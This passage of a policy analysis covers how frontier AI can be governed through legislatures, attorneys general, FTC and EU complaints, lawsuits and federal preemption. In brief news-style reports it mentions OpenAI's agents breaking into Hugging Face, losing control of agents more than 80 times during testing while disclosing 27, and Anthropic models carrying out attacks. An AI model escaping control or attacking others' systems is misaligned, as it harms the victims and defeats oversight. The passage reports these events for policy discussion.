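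The text is much weaker on enforcement. It lets the Energy Secretary issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fine or prison term for violating the moratorium. A later Congress could also lift the moratorium without meeting any of the listed conditions. The conditions would have political rather than legal force, because members would have to vote openly to let construction resume without the promised protections.

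### How outsiders take part

Most bills change in committee, so that is usually the best place for an outsider to intervene. In California, people can send a committee a letter or state a position at its hearing. Companies also do this, and they have more staff for it. In August 2024, an Assembly committee removed a proposed oversight agency from SB 1047 after Anthropic and others asked for changes. In Congress, the committee chooses its witnesses, and everyone else generally has to submit a written statement or persuade a member to offer an amendment.

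Outsiders can also press a bill's sponsor. In June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill for public comment. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, had begun running advertisements against such an override in Trahan's home state that week, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November, Trahan was proposing to leave stronger state laws in place. She may have been responding to the election results as much as to the advertisements.

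California voters can pass a statute themselves through an initiative. For the 2026 ballot, a petition needed about 547,000 valid signatures, or 5 percent of the votes cast in the previous election for governor. The legislature can't amend such a statute without voters' approval unless the measure allows it, which is a serious drawback where technical definitions go out of date quickly. New York has no statewide initiative, Illinois allows one only on the structure of its legislature, and none exists at the national level.

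Employees can tell legislators things that people outside the companies don't know. The Los Angeles Times reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the superintelligence ban, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that the most likely outcome on the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose a danger, but it was not written to protect those who endorse a bill. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower protection, even though supporters of the June draft had called for national standards on it.

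### Money in the campaigns

Companies and investors who want fewer state rules began spending early. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Much of it came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first announced target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own political groups, which concentrate on state races.

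Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, on the other side, had already raised more than six times that amount. Both sides kept raising money before November, so the final totals were probably higher. Because one of the largest gifts to the side that wants stricter laws came from a frontier developer, that side's supporters should ask which rules Anthropic would be less willing to pay to support.

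A legislator considering a bill like RAISE has to expect that kind of opposition. But advertising can't easily remove the reasons people worry about AI, and some of the candidates most closely identified with regulation won. Wiener and Will Lawrence of Michigan will enter the House in January. Lawrence campaigned against local data centers and called for a pause in AI development.

### Objections and replies

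Any law about frontier models has to define them, and legislators have settled on computing power mainly because developers can count it. But it is a rough measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today may take far fewer in a few years. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside the law. Congress could fix this by letting the department lower the threshold too.

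The financial thresholds leave another gap. A laboratory that spends billions on training before it sells anything would not count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act or SB 53, because both also require revenue. It would not need a safety plan or, under the federal bill, an audit, though it would still have to report incidents.

Some critics expect regulation to protect the biggest companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The thresholds mostly address this concern, since a startup with little revenue owes few of the duties. The worry that large developers shape the laws to suit themselves is harder to dismiss. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly required companies to publish what the leading ones already published voluntarily. The companies were much less receptive to rules that could have blocked the sale of a model.

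Competition with China is the objection members of Congress raise most often. When Sanders proposed the data center moratorium, Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union and that the United States could do the same with China. His superintelligence bill directs the government to seek such an agreement, but the American pause would take effect without one. His moratorium bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. No country has laws that meet all the bill's requirements, so the ban would apply almost everywhere, including to allies.

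Some company leaders have made it easier to answer the objection that a pause in one country would give competitors elsewhere time to catch up. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Sanders's office, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favoring a slowdown if other countries joined it. That condition hasn't been met, so the objection still applies to a pause in one country. It has much less force against audits and incident reports, which would take up a small part of a frontier developer's budget.

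Not everyone worried about superintelligence supports the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had also opposed the June draft because it overrode state laws, so his position is between the two bills.

### After the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill described here that the old Congress does not pass will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump could then veto the bill. If every member voted, Democrats would be 31 votes short of an override in the House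 and 11 short in the Senate.

Given these numbers, the FRONTIER Act seems more likely to pass than either of Sanders's bills. The act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan's new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If she goes ahead without him, the bill may pass the House in a stronger form but then lack the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

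Supporters of the data center moratorium also have better access to the House floor than before. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that Representative Jim McGovern, one of the moratorium's original cosponsors, joined other sitting and newly elected Democrats on November 17 to demand its passage. McGovern is the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which decides what bills reach the floor and what amendments members may offer. He could get the moratorium a vote if party leaders agreed, but most members of both parties rejected the idea when Sanders proposed it in March.

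Other members are drafting narrower bills. One by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

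Democrats disagree about which committee should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which can help write bills but can't hold them up or advance them.

State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and many legislatures will meet in January. Supporters of stricter rules could ask them to ban the release of any model that carries an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. They would still have to persuade governors, including Democratic ones. New York's Democratic governor removed such a ban from a bill, and California's vetoed a bill that contained one.

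## The case for using complaints, public comments and attorneys general

A new AI law takes months or years to pass, and a governor may weaken it, as New York's did. Attorneys general and regulators can start with the laws they already have. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, while the FRONTIER Act still awaited a vote in Congress. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office argued that California's rules against endangering and deceiving the public are not new, even if OpenAI's technology is, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

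The best evidence for this approach is a case that began two years earlier, in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware, without any new statute, got OpenAI to change its plans for who would control the company.

### Why a charity had to satisfy two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its founding certificate irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes. In 2019 it created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. In late 2024 it proposed to end that control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would own shares and fund work in areas like health care and education.

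A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors neglect its purpose, so the law makes the state responsible for enforcing it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets there. Khari Johnson of CalMatters reported that one of Bonta's deputies asked OpenAI in December 2024 what its assets were worth and how it planned to transfer them.

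Neither attorney general had a formal vote on OpenAI's restructuring plan, but either could have sued to block it. A lawsuit might easily have lasted past the end of 2025, and if OpenAI hadn't restructured by then, its lead investor, SoftBank, could have invested much less money. In practice, OpenAI needed both attorneys general to say they wouldn't object, so their review worked much like a permission point.

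Charity law gives attorneys general no comparable power over most other developers. Google, Meta and Anthropic, for example, started as businesses.

### What the two coalitions asked for

Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta at least twice to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status before larger coalitions took up the issue. On April 9, 2025, a group of about 60 nonprofits and labor organizations, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, filed a petition that obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) cited the 1990s, when California made nonprofit health providers that became businesses fund independent foundations with the value of their charitable assets. The petitioners wanted Bonta to sue OpenAI,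 halt the restructuring, and move the charity's assets to a nonprofit with an independent board.

Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, asked that OpenAI's own nonprofit keep control of the business. Its signatories thought no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's mission as well as control of a leading AI company. EyesOnOpenAI was more concerned with who held the nonprofit's wealth.

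On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Not for Private Gain replied that the new plan might not achieve much, because the company's directors could still weigh profit against the mission and only large shareholders could sue them for neglecting it. The group knew of no reported case of shareholders bringing such a suit. An attorney general can supervise the nonprofit's board, but this is of little use if that board has no real power over the business. The group therefore asked for the company's charter to include a duty to put the mission first. It also wanted either a nonprofit board that could fire the company's directors and executives or some other independent means of enforcement.

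OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a May 15 letter that it had changed its structure to pursue its mission despite "intense competition from for-profit companies". Obsolete, a publication that obtained the letter, concluded that the company mainly feared anything that would slow its fundraising.

### The conditions of October 2025

Both attorneys general dropped their objections in late October 2025 in return for commitments from OpenAI. The coalitions got about half of what they asked for.

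| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control of the business | Granted: it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
| The mission comes before profit | Granted for decisions about safety and security only |
| The nonprofit can fire the company's executives | Not among the conditions |
| Investors' profits stay capped | Not required, and OpenAI removed the cap |
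| The charity's assets go to an independent nonprofit | Not required; OpenAI's own nonprofit holds about 26 percent of the company |
| The nonprofit's board is independent of the company's | Partly: two directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year |

The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The agreement doesn't mention halting a training run, though the committee oversees how OpenAI develops its models.

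California also gained ways to monitor OpenAI. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and the state can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no right to veto the change. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, which benefits the state's budget more than public safety. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it.

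Bret Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit's stake, worth about $130 billion, made it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever. The petitioners had cited more than $300 billion in charitable assets. That was roughly investors' valuation of the whole company in spring 2025, so the petitioners were in effect claiming all of it for charity.

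Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Its board did try once, in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days and most of the directors who had removed him left. The new conditions give the nonprofit's directors clearer legal powers, but most of these directors also sit on the company's board, and they may still hesitate to use their powers against a company whose employees and investors want to go ahead.

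*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organization behind it. It found that success was often partial or reversible, and advises campaigners to keep up the pressure after a first victory. Because the study chose prominent, well-documented cases, it can't show how often such challenges succeed. But the OpenAI campaign fits the pattern. EyesOnOpenAI praised Bonta in 2025 for listening, then asked him in May 2026 to revisit the agreement, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). It also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. In another letter, it accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing over a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which several of them held shares.

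### From supervision to a lawsuit

The conditions had been in force for less than nine months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe "poses an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States", according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to report them. Such a report is probably the easiest way for an employee or a hacked company to contribute to a case.

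As far as press accounts show, Bonta's lawsuit relies on two general laws rather than the 2025 agreement. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community. Bonta says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

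The order matters more than the fines. The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would pay at most $200,000 for 80 incidents if each counted as one violation. The total could be much larger if a court counted a violation for each customer the company misled.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic has also disclosed attacks by its own models. No court has yet tested Bonta's claims. He took a political risk by suing, because investment in OpenAI and Anthropic has helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported.

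### What investigators can find out

The investigation has already produced information that the public didn't have. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta's office still lacks the details of most of the incidents. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has cooperated. Now that Bonta has sued, he can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath.

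A legislative committee can also obtain records and is freer to publish them. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None of the chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted deliveries of its H200 chips to China. The disclosure strengthened the push in Congress for tighter controls.

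When Democrats take over the committees in January, they plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee can embarrass a company and gather evidence for a bill, but it can't fine the company or order it to stop training a model.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Anyone can complain to the FTC, through a short online form or a long legal petition. The agency can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't settle individual disputes. It has no duty to investigate a complaint, and the person who complained can't sue to make it act.

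If the FTC's staff take an interest, the agency can demand documents and testimony, usually in private. It may then sue the company or negotiate a settlement, which it publishes for 30 days of public comment. Some settlements have required companies to delete software. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition models built with pictures from users it had misled. A frontier developer that obtained its training data by deception might face a similar order, but the law would be harder to apply to a model that is merely dangerous.

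In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. By July the agency had sent OpenAI a long list of questions, mainly about false statements that ChatGPT made about real people and a leak of users' data. The FTC didn't say whether the complaint had prompted the inquiry. It didn't stop OpenAI from releasing models, and two years later it had announced no charges. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to see whether they placed too great a burden on AI innovation.

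On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The inquiry could reach more of the industry than a suit against one company. But the president appoints the agency's commissioners, and in July it proposed letting federal law override some state AI laws, so campaigners can't count on the FTC to press the companies hard.

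The FTC can be slow even when it does act. It filed an antitrust suit against Meta in 2020 for monopolizing social networking and lost in November 2025. The judge relied partly on how much the market had changed since the case began (Batt and Dinçer, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). A case about a particular AI model could become outdated much sooner.

### Complaints under European law

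Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, any person or organization with grounds to think someone has broken the Act may complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision.

The European Commission instead enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 89, only "downstream providers", businesses that build a developer's model into their own products, have a specific right to complain about that developer. The complaint has to describe the facts, name the provisions at issue, and explain why the business thinks the developer broke them. Other people can send information to the AI Office, but the Commission doesn't have to open a case for either group. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a formal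 alert about a dangerous model, so a campaigner with good technical evidence may get further by persuading the panel than by writing to the Commission.

European privacy law gives complainants stronger rights, because they can go to court if a data protection authority ignores them for three months. It can also work quickly. In the week of the 2023 complaint to the FTC, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Within days, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and it restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italy had taken a frontier product off its market using a law written before ChatGPT existed. But the authority was protecting personal data, and OpenAI didn't have to make the model less capable.

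### What public comments change

A federal agency has to answer the significant comments on a rule it proposes, but it doesn't have to do what they ask. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, and whether the final rule moved that way. Agencies tended to move toward what businesses wanted, and did so more strongly when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. They found no similar movement toward what other groups wanted.

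These were mostly obscure rules, with about 50 comments each, so the results may not apply to a subject as prominent as AI. The study also can't fully separate influence from agreement, since officials may already have favored what businesses asked for. Still, it gives campaigners a reason to comment on dull technical rules, where companies may otherwise be almost the only commenters.

Sending more comments doesn't necessarily help. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, with fakes on both sides. In *Filtering Out the Bots*, Ryan Singel (2018) identified about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves and estimated that 99.7 percent of them opposed the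 repeal. The commission repealed the rule anyway. It had adopted the same rule in 2015 after about 4 million comments, most of them in favor. The commission's change from a Democratic to a Republican majority between the two decisions explains them better than the comments do.

The White House received about 10,000 comments in early 2025 when it asked what should go into its AI Action Plan. Because it was asking for ideas rather than proposing a rule, officials didn't have to answer any of them. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, and the plan published that July told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out money. This doesn't show that OpenAI's comment changed the plan, because President Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to AI. More than 400 actors, musicians and directors asked the White House to protect copyright from AI companies.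 The government published their letter, but the plan didn't mention copyright.

A detailed comment on a proposed rule can also preserve objections for a later lawsuit, because courts generally consider only objections that someone raised with the agency at the time. FERC's coming proposal on sharing grid costs will give opponents of data centers a chance to file such comments. No agency has proposed a comparable rule on training frontier models.

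### Who can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the nonprofits rely on the same kind of claims as Bonta and cite the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four.

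In federal court, even that estimate probably wouldn't give the nonprofits standing. The Supreme Court requires a future injury to be "certainly impending", or at least that there be a substantial risk of it. The nonprofits would also be suing over a danger that everyone shares and that an order against five companies might not remove. The NAACP's members, who live near xAI's turbines, don't have this problem, and neither do people who say ChatGPT has already harmed them or their relatives. Batt and Dinçer counted seven new suits over ChatGPT in November 2025. Those plaintiffs can win compensation or a safer chatbot, but a judge would have little reason to halt training because of their injuries.

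The nonprofits say they had to take staff and money from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, when it ruled that doctors opposed to abortion couldn't gain standing by spending money to campaign against a drug. But in 2023 California's highest court held that a medical association had lost "money or property" under the Unfair Competition Law when it diverted staff time to fight an insurer's policy. The nonprofits therefore have a much better chance of being heard in a state court. They would still have to persuade the judge that developing frontier models is an unfair practice or a nuisance, and that a court should stop it before a catastrophe occurs.

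An attorney general can sue without having suffered a personal injury, because the law lets the state sue on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land (2026)). In September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

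If a judge granted either request, a state court would impose the kind of restriction that legislatures have so far declined to pass, and OpenAI would certainly appeal. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and by then OpenAI had paused and resumed its most advanced training.

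## The case for one national rule and faster permits

If a Florida judge barred OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the order would affect ChatGPT users in every state, though only Floridians elected the attorney general who asked for it. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry think decisions this large belong to the federal government. They want Congress to replace the states' rules for AI developers with a single national rule, and federal agencies to approve data centers faster.

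### What a local refusal costs everyone else

A council deciding on a data center hears mostly from people who live near the site, because those who would have used the computing power are scattered across the country and don't know about the hearing. Each refusal may make sense for the town, but hundreds of them could leave the country with less computing power than most people would choose. Advocates of permitting reform make the same argument about power lines and wind farms. The loss of computing power could be substantial, since Hoplamazian writes in *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* that a data center facing local opposition has about a 50 percent chance of cancellation.

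A national rule could also protect some residents. Holly Buck worries that a project refused in one town will move to a place with weaker protections. National limits on noise and water use would apply in both places. But the administration has mostly tried to loosen federal environmental requirements.

State laws on AI models raise a similar problem. California's SB 53 governs how OpenAI and Anthropic manage risks to people everywhere, but a Texan who thinks it too strict or too weak can't vote for a California legislator. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump complained that states sometimes regulate beyond their borders. Courts might not strike down a law for that reason. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. Congress,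 however, can override such laws.

The industry complains most often about the burden on small firms. At a December 2026 panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do it. A large company can pay lawyers to work out such conflicts in every state, while a small one may leave the state. This is a good argument about apps and websites but a weak one about frontier models, because California's and New York's laws largely spare small companies.

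Business groups also cite figures that don't measure the effects of laws on frontier models. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its 2024 AI law. That law dealt with discrimination by automated systems, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but its data end in July 2025, before California or New York had enacted a law on frontier models.

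Supporters of a national rule also say that delay helps China. In January 2026 a coalition of groups asked Congress to temporarily override certain state laws, arguing that fragmented regulation threatened national security (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Delays could accumulate if fifty states each added a requirement, but the best-known interruptions of 2026 were not caused by state laws. OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped, and a federal department made Anthropic withdraw two models. The same department's approval of chip sales to Chinese buyers would probably have helped China more than an incident report filed with the state of California.

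The argument for a national rule is more persuasive when it concerns catastrophic risk. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous in every state, and the federal government runs the intelligence agencies, controls exports and can make treaties. Congress made nuclear safety a federal responsibility for similar reasons. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticized the government for having to improvise against a developer, using powers that nobody had designed for frontier AI, and it wants legislation as soon as possible.

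Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, would also leave such risks to the federal government, but he argues that states have acted on AI because Congress hasn't. He calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can use. According to a Lawfare article, however, real experiments have a hypothesis, a method of measuring results and an end, whereas a law like SB 53 usually stays on the books whether or not it works. A legislature could deal with that by giving its law an expiry date. Fiefia's point about Congress is harder to answer, since neither he nor Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group EPIC, expects Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

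### How CCIA reached $600 billion

In November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) attributes $561 billion of that to extra tax revenue and $39 billion to cheaper contracts.

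For the contracts, Wagener assumes that the government will spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research found that workers who use AI tools are 15 percent more productive. He reasons that if a national rule increased the use of AI at these contractors by 20 percent, their productivity would rise by 3 percent, and competition would make them pass the savings on to the government. Those savings would be 3 percent of $1.3 trillion, or $39 billion.

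He bases his tax estimate on a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. The federal government usually collects 17.3 percent of GDP, so it would gain about $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the decade.

But Wagener credits all of this gain to preemption. Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, and Wagener's calculation assumes that the economy would get none of it if states kept their laws. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, preemption would add about $56 billion in tax revenue. He calls his estimate conservative because other forecasts of AI's benefits are larger, but a larger forecast doesn't show that state laws would prevent those benefits. He also leaves out any harm that the laws might prevent. In another estimate, Wagener put the savings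 at up to $269 billion, less than half of this estimate.

### What the federal government has tried

| Step | Would it override state AI laws? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Yes, if enacted | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | No, it directs federal agencies | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No, it is a proposal to Congress | Congress has not enacted it |
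| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Probably not, even in final form | Still a proposal in late November |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, in three areas, if enacted | Awaiting action in the House |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration then sought to restrain the states without a new statute, mainly through Executive Order 14365.

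The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. A law it challenges stays in force unless a judge blocks it. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make states with those laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants, so a state might have to promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. The risk of losing that money could influence a poor state more than a lawsuit would.

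Butler replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as Broadband Breakfast reported. He is right, but the administration can sometimes get its way without that authority. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement. EPIC complained that the new version lacked many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, so the suits may only partly explain the change.

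A White House letter may have been enough to stop Fiefia's Utah bill on frontier developers' safety plans and incident reports. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent in 2026. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

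The administration's March 2026 framework asked Congress to override state laws on AI development and to stop states from punishing developers for what others do with their models. But states would keep their zoning laws, as Government Technology reported, so Upper Sandusky's cap on data centers would survive. The executive order likewise told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data centers, except through general permitting reforms.

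The FTC's proposed statement relies on the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The FTC argues that customers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly adjusts its model to serve an ideology deceives them. On this reasoning, federal law would override a state law that requires such adjustments, because the state law would require deception. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law as its example, although the governor had signed its replacement seven weeks earlier. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would also be poor examples, because they require plans and reports and don't regulate how a developer's model answers.

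Civil liberties groups objected to nearly every step of this argument. EPIC (2026) told the FTC that the agency hadn't shown how a company deceives anyone by obeying a state law. Public Knowledge, EFF (2026) and others argued in a joint comment that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the government the judge of which AI answers are accurate. Miller and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also doubted the statement would work. Noah Kenney, a consultant who commented on the proposal, told News From The States that it was more a form of political pressure.

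### An Illinois audit under three versions of one bill

Congress clearly can override state AI laws, but a bill needs votes from both parties. Jung (2026) made this point in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* about Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which would override state laws for three years. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter opposing the draft. They warned that technology companies would use the override clause to get state measures struck down in court.

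The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, covers fewer subjects, but its limits on state and city rules would last until Congress repealed them. At the December panel, Fiefia was still attacking the three-year clause, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states and cities to "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws to developers, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies.

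The clause would probably prevent a state from licensing frontier models. In the U.S. House of Representatives bill, outside audits include any requirement that a developer obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. Section 9 does not mention a simple ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, such as the one New York dropped from the RAISE Act. A state could argue that it may still pass such a ban, though developers would probably challenge it.

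Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit. Under the June draft of the federal bill, Illinois probably could not have enforced this requirement for three years, because it concerns how companies develop models. After that, the state could have resumed enforcement unless Congress had extended the suspension.

The July version would replace Illinois's audit with an annual federal audit of the same kind for large developers, if the state's requirement counts as "new". The bill doesn't define the word, and Illinois could argue that a requirement already in state law when Congress acts is not new. But the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois law, along with California's and New York's, as a target of the clause, and a judge might give that some weight. Illinois could no longer make the audit stricter if the federal one replaced it, but its attorney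 general could sign up to receive the audit reports and go to court over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each.

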